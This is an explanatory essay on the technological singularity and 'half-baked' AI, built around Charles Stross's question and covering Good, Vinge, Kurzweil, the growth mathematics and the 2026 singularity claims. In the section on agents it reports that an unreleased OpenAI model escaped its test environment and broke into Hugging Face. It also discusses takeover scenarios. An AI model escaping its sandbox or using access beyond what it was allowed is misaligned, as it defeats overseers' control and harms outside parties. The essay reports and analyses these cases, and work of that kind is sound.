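# Whether a technological singularity will occur, or whether half-baked AI will shape society instead

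## Charles Stross and the origin of the question

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology changes too fast or too strangely for people to foresee or steer. In most versions of the idea, artificial intelligence (AI) causes it. Machines become good enough at designing machines that each generation produces a better one, sooner than the last, and people can no longer follow what is happening. Mathematicians raised the possibility in the 1950s and 1960s, science fiction writers took it up, and some people who now run AI companies say it may already have begun.

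The British novelist Charles Stross wrote *Accelerando* (2005), one of the best-known stories about a singularity. In 2025, he told the news agency AFP that he was now imagining a future in which the promise of a singularity fails. "What if there is not a singularity but everybody believes in it?" he asked. "What if we get half-baked versions of the tech?"

Stross used "the tech" to mean more than AI. It also covered hopes such as minds that live on inside computers and a humanity that spreads through the universe. Most of what he described does not exist, but people use AI every day, so AI is the part of his question that anyone can check against evidence.

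### Accelerando and its author

Stross worked as a pharmacist and then as a programmer before he began writing full time in 2000, according to Locus' *Charles Stross* (2016). His novel *Accelerando* (2005) draws on his time as a programmer. He told AFP that he had been an overworked coder at a dotcom-era startup, "trying to bottle up all the future shock I was living with". He wrote the opening story, "Lobsters", in 1998. *Asimov's SF Magazine* published it in June 2001 and the other eight stories that make up the novel by December 2004, according to the publication history in *Accelerando*. The novel won the Locus Award, and SF Encyclopedia's *Stross, Charles*, an entry in the genre's main reference work, ranks it as the fullest attempt in science fiction to show what a singularity would do to human life.

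The plot follows three generations of one family. Manfred Macx, an entrepreneur of the 2010s, has trouble remembering who he is without his smart glasses, and gets involved with lobsters whose minds now run on a computer. Kirkus Reviews' *ACCELERANDO* describes his chief worry as his ex-wife Pamela, an accountant who chases him round the world over a huge bill for back taxes. Their daughter Amber copies her own mind into a computer and sends the copy in a tiny starship to another star, where it finds that microscopic AIs have surrounded the star and are turning all the spare matter into more of themselves. HiLobrow's *HADRON AGE SF (42)* takes this to be the inevitable end of a singularity in any solar system. The same happens in ours, where machines take Mercury apart and rebuild it as a cloud of solar-powered computers around the sun. By the time of Amber's son Sirhan, who lives in a habitat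 floating in Saturn's upper atmosphere, the minds in the cloud are so far beyond human ones that nobody outside can tell what they are doing.

AFP called this an exhilarating story, and it is, as well as a funny one, but Stross insists that it is also about the end of the human species. When a writer on LessWrong, a forum where people argue about AI and its risks, discussed the novel as a picture of the future, Stross commented that the book was "a lot less optimistic" than people think. The narrator, Aineko, looks like the family's cat but is an AI with no goodwill toward anyone, and it has worked out that people are easier to manipulate if it looks like a pet. By the eighth of the nine chapters, most of humanity is dead because AIs have outcompeted it, and the human "survivors" in the last chapter are simulations that Aineko runs for its own purposes. Stross made the same point in May 2026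 on Hacker News, a programmers' forum where he posts as cstross, writing that nobody should call the book techno-optimistic or pro-AI, since the whole species is extinct by the end.

This is easy to miss, and the writer on LessWrong admitted to having missed or forgotten it. Readers who trust the narrator get a family saga in which some people survive, but the story is much bleaker for those who remember who the narrator is. *Stross on Singularity*, a post on the economics blog Overcoming Bias, notes that so many other readers took Stross for a believer that he published an essay against the singularity in 2011 to correct them.

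In *Accelerando*, the last human refugees, in exile at the edge of the solar system, have to put up with a flood of machine-made copies of historical personalities. Stross now describes these copies as AI slop (the current term for low-quality machine-made content) and compares the flood to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker swamps a computer with junk requests until it stops working. The book therefore includes some half-baked technology, although the superhuman kind does the killing.

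The novel Stross is working on now has no superhuman AI. He began it in 2015, and when he described it on LessWrong he hoped it would be published in two or three years. It is a space opera set in the far future, with no singularity, copying of minds into computers, or simulated afterlife, and beings of human intelligence have no way to build an AI like Aineko. Stross supposes that the futurist beliefs of today's Silicon Valley, which the critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres labelled TESCREAL, turn out to be a good template for evangelical religions, and that technological civilisations keep adopting them. This leads to war over who will set the rules in what Stross, speaking to AFP, called an "upload heaven that nobody's actually built yet".

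Stross is a sceptic, and the wording of his question favours the answer he expects. In the same comments he dismissed the AI of the day as a hype bubble and was "pretty certain" that it would burst within a few months. A forecast of when a bubble will burst is a poor guide to what AI can do, and both halves of the question can be assessed without relying on that forecast or on his opinion of the industry.

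Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have since given the opposite answer. In the summer of 2026 they said that AI may already have reached the singularity, as reported in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the industry, called the idea "laughable". They cannot all mean the same thing by "singularity", partly because of where the word came from.

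### From Ulam to Kurzweil

The term "singularity" comes from mathematics. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that a mathematical singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because its value goes towards infinity. For example, 1/x does this as x shrinks to zero. In a technological singularity, the rate of progress rises sharply.

Stanislaw Ulam, a Polish-American mathematician, put the word "singularity" into print in this sense in 1958, in a memorial of his friend John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to both men to be approaching some "essential singularity" in human history, beyond which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Ulam reported this brief remark from memory. It concerns technology in general and does not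 explain why progress should keep accelerating.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes alongside Alan Turing during the war, described the mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself, and those machines could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

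I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines, but others have disputed this ever since. The next machine might be only slightly better, or take a long time to build, and if each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress may slow down instead of exploding. Writers now call this process recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI does the research that makes its successors more capable. An intelligence explosion requires this kind of self-improvement, which could also go on for years without causing one.

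Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, applied Ulam's word "singularity" to the mechanism Good had described. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he argued that people would soon be able to create superhuman intelligence and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He expected the change to come "faster than any technical revolution seen so far" and thought the triggering event might surprise even the researchers responsible. The essay made the singularity a topic in its own right. According to SF Encyclopedia, Vinge's concept shaped Stross's career more than any other influence.

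Much of the discussion then moved to Extropians, a mailing list popular with technically minded people in the years before social media. Stross read it and took ideas from it for *Accelerando*. He remembers "some interesting and very odd people" with strong libertarian leanings. Their interests, which also feature in the novel, ranged from self-improving AI to space colonies and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them).

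Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who later joined Google, brought the idea to a mass readership. Stross thinks Kurzweil "strip-mined" the Extropians list for his books, which may be true, though Kurzweil had been publishing on intelligent machines since 1990. His own contribution was the "law of accelerating returns" in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which holds that technological progress grows exponentially because whenever one technology nears its limits, people invent another that continues the growth. *The Singularity Is Near* followed in September 2005, two months after *Accelerando*. Kurzweil expects AI to be able to do everything a human can by 2029, and human intelligence to increase a billionfold by 2045 as people merge with their machines.

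Kurzweil's singularity is quite different from Good's. Good described machines improving machines while people looked on and hoped the machines would stay docile. Kurzweil instead has people merging with the machines and advancing with them. His version also relies on exponential growth, which never reaches infinity at any date, so he can use the mathematical term "singularity" only as a metaphor.

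### The terms

An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training rather than from rules written by hand. Programmers set up a very large collection of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure changes them a little at a time until the program does well on many examples. The models behind chatbots learn this way from enormous amounts of text.

An agent is a model with a task and the tools to carry it out. It can run programs, check the results, and try something else if they are bad, often for a long time and without a person approving each step. This independence makes agents both useful and troublesome. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped the closed environment where the company was testing it and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and training data. According to the experts Live Science cites, the model was only trying to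 follow its instructions as efficiently as possible.

Musk counted break-ins of this sort, along with AI's solutions to open problems in mathematics, among his signs that the singularity had arrived. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, blamed the Hugging Face break-in on bad engineering, because the companies had not properly sealed off the test environment, which is routine work in other industries. Crowcroft has a good case about the break-in, but bad engineering does not explain the mathematical results. The news from those few months therefore included evidence of both shoddy and remarkable systems.

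Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best people at virtually every intellectual task. Aineko is a superintelligence, while a machine that could replace a competent accountant, lawyer or programmer, and do no more than that, would be an AGI. Marcus's complaint about Musk and Altman rests on this difference, because a singularity is usually understood to lie beyond AGI, and he does not think AI has reached even AGI.

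Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. A hard takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years to decades. The speed determines whether anyone has time to react. Stross titled the three parts of *Accelerando* "Slow Takeoff", "Point of Inflexion" and "Singularity", and his characters live through the change over several decades. Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) depicts a hard takeoff, in which explorers in an ancient archive revive a malign AI that bootstraps itself to superintelligence and kills them. One reader in the LessWrong discussion argued that the speeds differ because Stross's civilisation has to dismantle planets to build enough computing hardware, whereas Vinge's AI needs only the right algorithm. Another reader objected that Vinge's AI also depends on a region of space where unusually powerful computation is possible. The serious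 literature on takeoff contains the same disagreement about how far hardware and ideas can substitute for each other.

Mind uploading means copying a person's mind into a computer, where it would continue to run. Uploading and the singularity often appear together, as they do in Kurzweil's and Stross's books, but neither requires the other. AI could far surpass humanity without anyone ever uploading a mind. Crowcroft, who calls uploading "total gibberish right now", suspects that promoters of AI deliberately conflate it with the singularity, and the singularity with AGI.

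### Three questions in one

Stross's two sentences contain three questions, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

Good's argument for a runaway depends on whether AI that does AI research makes each advance come faster than the last. For most of the idea's history, people could only reason about this, but AI companies now use AI in their own research, which gives people something to measure.

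AI can be useful enough for millions of people to rely on it and still be unreliable or badly suited to the jobs they give it. How much such AI changes society depends at least as much on employers, schools, courts and hospitals as on the technology itself. The evidence comes from studies of work and of how earlier technologies spread.

People who expect a singularity invest money, choose careers and lobby governments because of that belief, whether or not it is right. Stross imagines the belief leading to holy wars in the far future, but its nearer effects are on budgets and laws.

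A singularity could occur and half-baked AI could still shape society, although the word "instead" in the usual title for these questions suggests that only one can happen. An intelligence explosion could be under way inside a few laboratories while the nearest hospital is still struggling with software that invents patients' medical histories. Half-baked AI could also be a stage on the way to something better, as the first motor cars were, or the technology could stay half-baked for a generation.

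## What would count as a singularity

Whether Altman and Musk are right depends on what counts as a singularity. People use the word in four main senses: a point beyond which nobody can predict the future, an explosion of machine intelligence, a long and steady acceleration of technology, or a quantity that approaches infinity by a certain date. Some events would count in one sense but not in the others.

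### Four senses of the word

Vinge used "singularity" to mean a horizon beyond which people cannot predict the future. According to the essay *Is This the Singularity?*, he thought superhuman intelligence would force people to discard their old models of the world because new rules would apply. The idea is that nobody can predict what a far more intelligent being will do without being about as intelligent.

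A horizon would be closing in if well-informed people could foresee the main developments in technology five years ahead, later only one year ahead, and later still only a few months. If their five-year forecasts stay as good as they ever were, there is no horizon. This is hard to test because long-range forecasts of technology have always been poor, so there is little skill to lose, and an event that astonishes the public may not surprise a specialist. Many definitions of the singularity also confuse foresight with control. People can predict some events they can't control, such as an eclipse, and can control some things without seeing far ahead, such as a car in fog.

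Good meant an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement of a given size takes less time than the last because AI is doing the research. Faster progress alone would not confirm this, since a company can also speed up by buying more chips or hiring more people. If AI did nearly all the research and progress still did not accelerate, that would be evidence against Good's idea. Until AI does that much, slow progress is only weak evidence against an explosion.

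Kurzweil used "singularity" to mean the acceleration itself. His claim holds up if, for example, the power of computers keeps doubling at regular intervals for decades, and fails if an old technology reaches its limits and nothing replaces it. This is the easiest sense to test, but it gives no reason to call any particular year the singularity, because an exponential curve has the same shape everywhere. Feeling that we have reached a critical moment isn't evidence that we have, because from any point on such a curve, as University of Sussex neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science, "things will always look impossibly steep in front of you" and flat behind.

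Kurzweil gets his date of 2045 by choosing a billionfold increase in human intelligence, or about thirty doublings, as the threshold. If he had chosen twenty or forty doublings, he would have got a different date from the same curve. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes Kurzweil's singularity as an unmistakable break. Any such break must come from people merging with machines, because the curve has none.

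### Growth that reaches infinity

In the literal, mathematical sense, a singularity is a date at which some quantity becomes infinite. Ordinary exponential growth never gets there. Write x for the quantity, such as the ability of AI on some scale, and dx/dt for the rate at which it increases. Exponential growth follows the equation

dx/dt = a·x

where a is a constant growth rate. At 3% a year, x doubles about every 23 years for ever, and it is still finite on any date anyone could name.

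To reach infinity, x has to grow at a percentage rate that itself rises as x rises. The simplest equation for this is

dx/dt = a·x^(1+e)

where e is a number above 0 (and has nothing to do with the constant 2.718). The larger e is, the more strongly progress feeds back on itself. Dividing both sides by x^(1+e) and integrating gives

x^(−e) = x0^(−e) − a·e·t

where x0 is the value at the start. The right-hand side falls in a straight line as time passes. When it reaches zero, x is infinite, and this happens at

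t = 1/(a·e·x0^e)

If x0 = 1, a = 0.03 per year and e = 0.5, then t = 1/(0.03 × 0.5 × 1), which is about 67 years.

| Years from the start | x with exponential growth | x with e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| 60 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 66 | 7.2 | 10,000 |
| 66⅔ | 7.4 | infinite |

With e = 0.5, the first doubling takes 19.5 years, the next 13.8 and the one after that 9.8. Each takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 67 years. For the first twenty years, though, the two columns are so close that they would be hard to tell apart with slightly noisy measurements, so people can reasonably expect very different futures from the same short run of data.

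*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) applies the general result to AI that improves itself, using p for the exponent 1+e. If p is above 1 and ability grows at least as fast as in the equation, ability becomes infinite no later than the date in the formula. If p is 1 or less and a stays within some bound, ability never becomes infinite. The date also depends on how far p is above 1. With e = 0.01 and everything else as before, ability becomes infinite after 3,333 years.

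Real limits always intervene before then. AI runs on chips, which need electricity and cooling and have to move data in and out of memory. Jafari and colleagues treat each of these needs as a ceiling on improvement, and they include Landauer's limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit of information. As x nears a ceiling, its growth slows and the equation no longer applies. The infinity is therefore a sign that the model fails before that date. Black holes are a similar case in physics. *Is This the Singularity?* explains that the equations of relativity stop making sense at a black hole's singularity, much as dividing by zero makes no sense.

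The formula does not show how soon the model will fail. In the worked example, x might level off at 3 or at 10,000, and a ten-thousandfold increase in AI ability could disrupt human affairs as much as an infinite one. So it is a mistake to dismiss this kind of growth just because it cannot reach infinity.

Nobody can observe an infinity, so evidence could at most confirm that doubling times kept shrinking by about the same proportion through many doublings. If they stop shrinking, the hypothesis has failed. Jafari and colleagues propose testing the hypothesis by plotting the speed of improvement against the level of ability, both on logarithmic scales, and checking whether the slope is above 1.

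The choice of scale can change the answer. Suppose a test score grows exponentially, so that plotting its speed of improvement against the score on logarithmic axes gives a slope of exactly 1. If the examiners add 10 points to every score, the slope at a score of 20 becomes 2, which wrongly suggests runaway growth even though the AI has not changed. Intelligence has no agreed zero, unlike weight and distance, so a slope measured on benchmark scores (results on standard sets of test questions) needs careful interpretation.

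### Naming the quantity

The philosopher David Thorstad is a sceptic, but his definition of a singularity hypothesis is useful to both sides. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he follows earlier work by Ammon Eden and colleagues in saying that such a hypothesis must name a quantity, claim that its growth will accelerate, and claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. In the version he examines, the quantity is the general intelligence of AI systems, which grows through recursive self-improvement until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and humanity's fate depends on them.

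"Accelerate" is ambiguous. When a quantity goes from 1 to 2 to 4, its growth accelerates in absolute terms because it gains more at each step, but its relative growth is steady because it doubles each time. Exponential growth accelerates only in the absolute sense, and it can be slow. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty years.

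Most people who model an intelligence explosion have therefore assumed growth that approaches infinity in finite time. Thorstad cites a model by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute. In that model, the first doubling of intelligence takes seven and a half months. After 17.9 months intelligence is a thousand times its starting level, and the curve heads for infinity at the 18-month mark.

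Thorstad also insists that the growth has to last, and he gives world population as an example of growth that did not. Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and for much of that time the growth rate was rising too. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues found a curve that fitted the past data well and predicted that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The real figure for 2026 is a little over 8 billion, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the total would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

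The discontinuity is the hardest part to define. The philosopher David Chalmers describes a hypothetical machine as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse, but nobody knows how to measure the gap between a mouse and a person, let alone an equal gap above the person. Thorstad is willing to accept the idea of general intelligence for the sake of argument, but he asks what it could mean for the intelligence of AI to have grown 33 million times in fifty years, as claimed in one argument. A claim about something measurable, such as how long a fixed amount of research progress takes, would be much easier to check.

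### Whether it has already happened

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, thinks the singularity was the industrial revolution and that it ended in 1918. He calls this a "semi-crank pet notion" in a short blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), where he checks the period against a list of features expected of a singularity. Technology grew exponentially, and even geniuses could not predict its course. It transformed how people lived and thought, abolished old limits of distance and time, and joined people to machines. His examples of superhuman systems are markets and bureaucracies, which process huge amounts of information, tend to spread, and operate without regard for the people inside them.

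The industrial revolution fits well with the idea of a singularity as a horizon beyond which people can't predict the future. Nobody in 1750 could have described the world of 1918, with its telephones, submarines and mass electorates. The industrial revolution also fits the idea of a singularity as steadily accelerating change, though Kurzweil would deny that the acceleration stopped in 1918.

People designed the machines throughout the industrial revolution, so it was not an intelligence explosion. Lathes helped engineers make better lathes, but as Crowcroft pointed out to Live Science, people have used tools to make better tools since they worked with flint. Good's argument depends on a machine that can design a better machine itself. Economic growth also sped up and then settled at about 2% a year per person in the countries that led the way, rather than accelerating towards infinity.

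Shalizi's argument shows that the horizon sense of a singularity is easy to meet. If the industrial revolution qualifies, then societies can live through a singularity, historians can explain it afterwards, and there might be several. His checklist also leaves out how long the change took. The industrial revolution lasted well over a century, which gave parliaments time to pass factory acts and cities time to build sewers. Vinge expected his singularity to be faster than any earlier technical revolution, so the industrial revolution was too slow by his standard.

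### The declarations of 2026

Sam Altman said "We are now, like, in the singularity" in *How to Start a Startup*, an episode of Ti Morse's podcast Relentless dated 25 July 2026. Morse had asked him what drives the heads of technology companies. Altman replied that ten years earlier the singularity had been a far-off dream that he and his colleagues discussed over lunch "in a very not serious way" (The Indian Express, *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*). He said that AI had been advancing exponentially, with no single tipping point.

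This is Kurzweil's sense, or close to it. News reports often gave a stronger one. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) described the threshold as the point where AI can improve itself, which is much closer to Good's sense, but Altman does not mention self-improvement in the remarks it quotes. His own claim is fairly weak, because if AI has been on one exponential curve for ten years, then 2016 was in the singularity as much as 2026 was.

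He had used stronger language in a June 2025 blog post, "The Gentle Singularity", where he wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return. But in the same post he forecast that AI would produce new scientific insights by 2026 and that robots would do physical work by 2027. People who can make forecasts like these have not reached Vinge's horizon, and the first one came true. In 2026, according to *Is This the Singularity?*, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing fluids. This was a great achievement for AI, but Altman had foreseen something like it, which counts slightly against the idea that nobody can see ahead.

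Altman also told Morse that the curve could still "go one way or another", which would mean people can still steer it. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that if the change begins while daily life seems normal and people are in charge, anyone can treat each new ability as another sign that it has begun. To avoid this problem, Altman would need to say what he expects *not* to see.

Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" on X but gave no definition. His evidence was that AI had exceeded the limits people assumed it had, which fits the horizon sense best. But Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, notes that Musk had said the same in January and similar things as far back as 2017, so the events of the summer cannot have convinced him.

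Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, was more careful. In May he said that humanity was standing at the "foothills of the singularity", as reported in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. This places the singularity ahead of us, and it could fit any of the senses except perhaps Kurzweil's, which involves a smooth curve with no distinct early stage.

The people who replied to these announcements did not share a definition either. In remarks to Business Insider, quoted by The Week, Bostrom compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which a traveller could cross without noticing. He means a point of no return, so nobody could rule out that the singularity in this sense has already happened, or confirm it until much later. But he used Good's sense when he discussed the evidence. He saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but compared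 today's AI to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job", because it cannot keep learning as it works.

Marcus rightly complained that none of the people announcing the singularity had defined it. His own case uses several tests. One is whether technology has accelerated beyond human control, and he says it has not, since people could "perfectly well shut this stuff off". Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez something similar: OpenAI was able to shut down the models that attacked Hugging Face, and those models had never set their own goals. This is good evidence that humans have not already lost control, but weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, which could begin while people could still shut the models down.

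Marcus also points to employers who boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehire people, and to ten tasks he drew up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. The tasks include writing screenplays good enough for an Oscar and legal briefs without invented cases. AI might fail these tests of AGI and still become very good at AI research, so Good's mechanism could start anyway.

The most detailed reply came from two professors at the University of Sydney, Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. They take the term to require a machine that exceeds human intelligence and repeatedly improves itself, and they argue that current AI does neither. A model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, are fixed once training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. To make a better model, a company has to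 run the training again, with new data, thousands of chips and a great deal of energy.

All of this is true of the models they describe, but it does not rule out an explosion in Good's sense. His machine designs a better machine and does not have to alter itself. A model with frozen weights can still write the code and run the experiments that lead to its successor. Riemer and Peter make a better point when they say that people start every round of this work, because people then limit how fast the cycle can run.

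Riemer and Peter also reject the comparison between human and machine intelligence. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can manage, so they think the two can't be ranked on a single scale. This objection is a serious problem for Thorstad's version of the hypothesis, in which general intelligence is the quantity that grows, and for Good's definition of a machine that surpasses people at everything. It matters less to the mechanism Good described, which requires only that AI surpass people at designing better AI.

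None of the four senses of "singularity" requires AI to be conscious. A machine with no inner life could set off an intelligence explosion if it were good enough at research. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as speculative and "made up", but his view of machine consciousness does not bear on whether a singularity will occur.

### A singularity in the economy

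A weaker sense of the word doesn't require superhuman minds. Tim O'Reilly and Mike Loukides, of the technology publisher O'Reilly, describe an "economic singularity", in which AI becomes able to do most of the cognitive work people now do and transforms the economy within this decade. They distinguish this from the fuller singularity of von Neumann, Good, Vinge and Kurzweil. In their scenario, a much larger share of economic output goes to the owners of capital rather than workers, and the companies and countries that master AI first gain a growing lead. They contrast this with a future in which AI takes decades to spread, as earlier technologies did, and think something in between is most likely.

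In Thorstad's terms, the quantity here is the share of cognitive work that AI can do. It cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot grow to infinity, and a fast rise must eventually level off. Economists can also try to measure it, which is a great advantage over using intelligence as the quantity. They would have to decide whether to count the work AI *could* do or the work it does, because an office may keep employing people for years after a machine could replace them.

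An economic singularity could come without an intelligence explosion, if AI reached the level of a competent office worker and then stopped improving. An explosion could also start inside a laboratory years before it affected wages or employment. The singularity O'Reilly and Loukides describe does not require AI to do its work perfectly, or in every field at once. AI that made many mistakes could bring it about if the AI were cheap and employers tolerated the results.

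## What half-baked AI means and how uneven AI is

By "half-baked" AI, Stross seems to have meant something close to cheap AI that makes many mistakes, used by employers who tolerate the mistakes. He did not define the term when he spoke to AFP, so any definition has to be inferred from his other remarks and from writers with similar worries. AI can reasonably be called half-baked when people use it widely even though it is uneven in ability, unreliable at tasks it can do, or poorly suited to the work they give it.

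The definition of half-baked AI includes wide use because a bad program that never leaves the laboratory does not shape society. Stross's phrase can describe either AI that is still being developed or AI that was released unfinished.

### The spamularity

One of Stross's jokes comes closer to a definition. Writing on social media as cstross, he said in *THOUGHT FOR THE DAY*, "The singularity has been cancelled." He said people were getting the "spamularity" instead, his name for "wall to wall spam generators" tuned to convince the gullible that the generators are intelligent.

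Stross used the word "spamularity" long before ChatGPT, in a blog post on 22 December 2010 that the linguist Mark Liberman quoted and answered in Language Log's *The case of the missing spamularity*. Stross assumed for the sake of argument that human-level AI is possible, and suggested that it would first appear in junk email. Spammers write software that makes advertisements look like personal messages, other programmers write filters to catch them, and each side's improvements force the other to improve. The spammers are in effect building machines to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine's written conversation from a person's, while their opponents build machines to act as the judge. Stross thought this contest might lead to machines that could really use language, and to a world where most conversation was advertising "pretending to be meat".

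Liberman objected that spam was not getting any cleverer. Programs were flooding his blog with comments, including one that praised it as a "fantabulous journal billet". He suspected that spammers earn more by sending more messages than by writing better ones. A reader called Barry added that professional AI researchers would probably solve the problem before spammers did. Research laboratories did produce convincing machine-written text first, and spammers could then use it without having to win an arms race.

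The joke has therefore changed meaning. In 2010 the spamularity was a route to real machine intelligence, but in the later post it is what people get instead. Posting as cstross, Stross went further in *LLMs are spam generators*, writing that large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are nothing but spam generators. A reader, ViennaMike, replied that intelligent people can disagree about whether these models do more good than harm, but that nobody can claim on the evidence that they produce only spam. The mathematics of 2026 leaves no doubt that ViennaMike was right. Another commenter rightly noted that programmers who use AI to write code have a very different experience of it from the general public, who see only a "magic talking box".

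Donald Knuth, the computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, described much the same situation with less contempt. On 7 April 2023 he had a student put twenty questions to ChatGPT, and he sent his comments on the answers to Stephen Wolfram, the designer of Mathematica. Knuth (2023) found it fascinating that novelists had written for decades about life after a singularity, but that, as far as he knew, none had realised it would almost surely be preceded by a world in which machines are, say, "0.01% intelligent" and millions of people can talk to them at practically no cost.

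He was slightly unfair to novelists. Stross had imagined something like this in 2010, though in a blog post. Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* (1979) features a spaceship whose doors and computer have cheerful personalities that nobody on board wants. But fiction about slightly intelligent machines that everybody uses is rare compared with fiction about superhuman ones.

### Uneven, unreliable, or in the wrong job

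AI is uneven when it is superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy, which researchers often call jaggedness. Knuth's transcript has good examples from an early model. When he asked ChatGPT for a sonnet that is also a haiku, which is impossible, it wrote a poem that was neither, though he thought most of the lines scanned beautifully. When he asked for a sentence made only of five-letter words, three of the eight words it wrote were the wrong length. A single figure such as 0.01% can't describe such uneven ability. Riemer and Peter's objection to ranking people and machines on one scale applies to weak machines as much as to strong ones.

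An unreliable model can do a task but doesn't do it every time, or does it for one wording of a question and not for another. Knuth asked ChatGPT what he would say to Wolfram about ChatGPT, then what Wolfram would say to him, and got dramatically different responses to these nearly identical questions. Unreliability does most harm when wrong answers look like right ones. ChatGPT said that Leon Uris's novel *The Haj* has 51 chapters and an epilogue, in three parts, each with its own title. It actually has 77 chapters and no epilogue. Knuth thought this answer read like the best so far, and that someone who didn't know the book could hardly have doubted it. If ChatGPT had failed obviously at such questions, people would have stopped asking them.

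AI is badly fitted to the work when an organisation gives it a job it can't yet do well enough, or one that never suited it. The fault is mostly in that decision rather than in the model. The same program could be a good assistant to a lawyer who looks up every case it cites, but a disaster for one who files its drafts unread.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe a mild and probably common version of this in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). They call a technology "so-so" if it is just good enough for firms to adopt but hardly more productive than the workers it replaces. Automation takes tasks away from workers, but it also cuts costs, which makes the economy richer and raises the demand for labour elsewhere. So-so automation cuts costs so little that it hardly raises that demand to make up for the lost tasks.

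Suppose a task accounts for 2% of all costs in an economy and a machine does it for 5% less than people do. Firms have a reason to replace every worker who does that task, but the economy saves only 5% of 2%, or 0.1% of its costs. A machine that did the task for 80% less would replace the same workers and save 1.6%. The result is worse if the machine's mistakes harm people outside the firm. For example, a company that automates its telephone line saves wages, while its customers spend half an hour failing to reach a person. Nobody's accounts include that lost time, so the company can profit from a machine that leaves society as a whole worse off.

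A technology can be so-so without being half-baked. For example, a self-service checkout that never breaks down may still save very little. But AI is often both, because somebody has to find and correct its errors, and the cost of that work reduces the savings.

### Bubbles, slow spread and slow takeoffs

Whether AI is half-baked is a separate question from whether it is a bubble. In a bubble, investors pay more for companies than their profits will ever justify, which can happen even when the technology is excellent. British investors lost fortunes after the railway mania of the 1840s, but the trains kept running. Poor technology can also make money for years, as spam does. Stross tends to make both complaints at once, but a crash in AI shares would be weak evidence about how well the models work.

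The idea of half-baked AI also differs from "normal technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's thesis that AI is powerful but will spread through society gradually, as electricity did. Their thesis is about how fast AI spreads, while "half-baked" describes its quality. Speed and quality can vary separately, since excellent AI could take decades to get into hospitals and shoddy AI could reach every phone in a month.

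A slow takeoff is harder to tell apart from half-baked AI. Over those years or decades, AI would presumably master some tasks long before others, and people would start using it before it was ready. The early years would look more or less like what Stross describes. Knuth also places his feebly intelligent machines before a singularity rather than in place of one.

Half-baked AI is an alternative to a singularity only if it stays half-baked for a generation or more. If it gets much better after a few years, its early faults are no argument against a singularity. To find out which is happening, researchers have to give successive models the same tasks and see whether the faults go away, because a list of today's faults doesn't show how long they will last.

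### Open problems in mathematics

In 2026 AI was at its strongest in pure mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a study djbinder published on LessWrong in early December, covers the 100 open problems in the subject that papers mention most often. Thirty-two of them were solved in the six months before publication, during a wave of results by AI. That is more than were solved in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when no single year had more than four.

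Some of these problems had been famous for decades. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes one of them, the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's AI proved in October. It implies that for many problems of finding the best arrangement, such as a timetable, it is extremely hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. In the same month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the proof was ready on 18 October, and by the next day it had been written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

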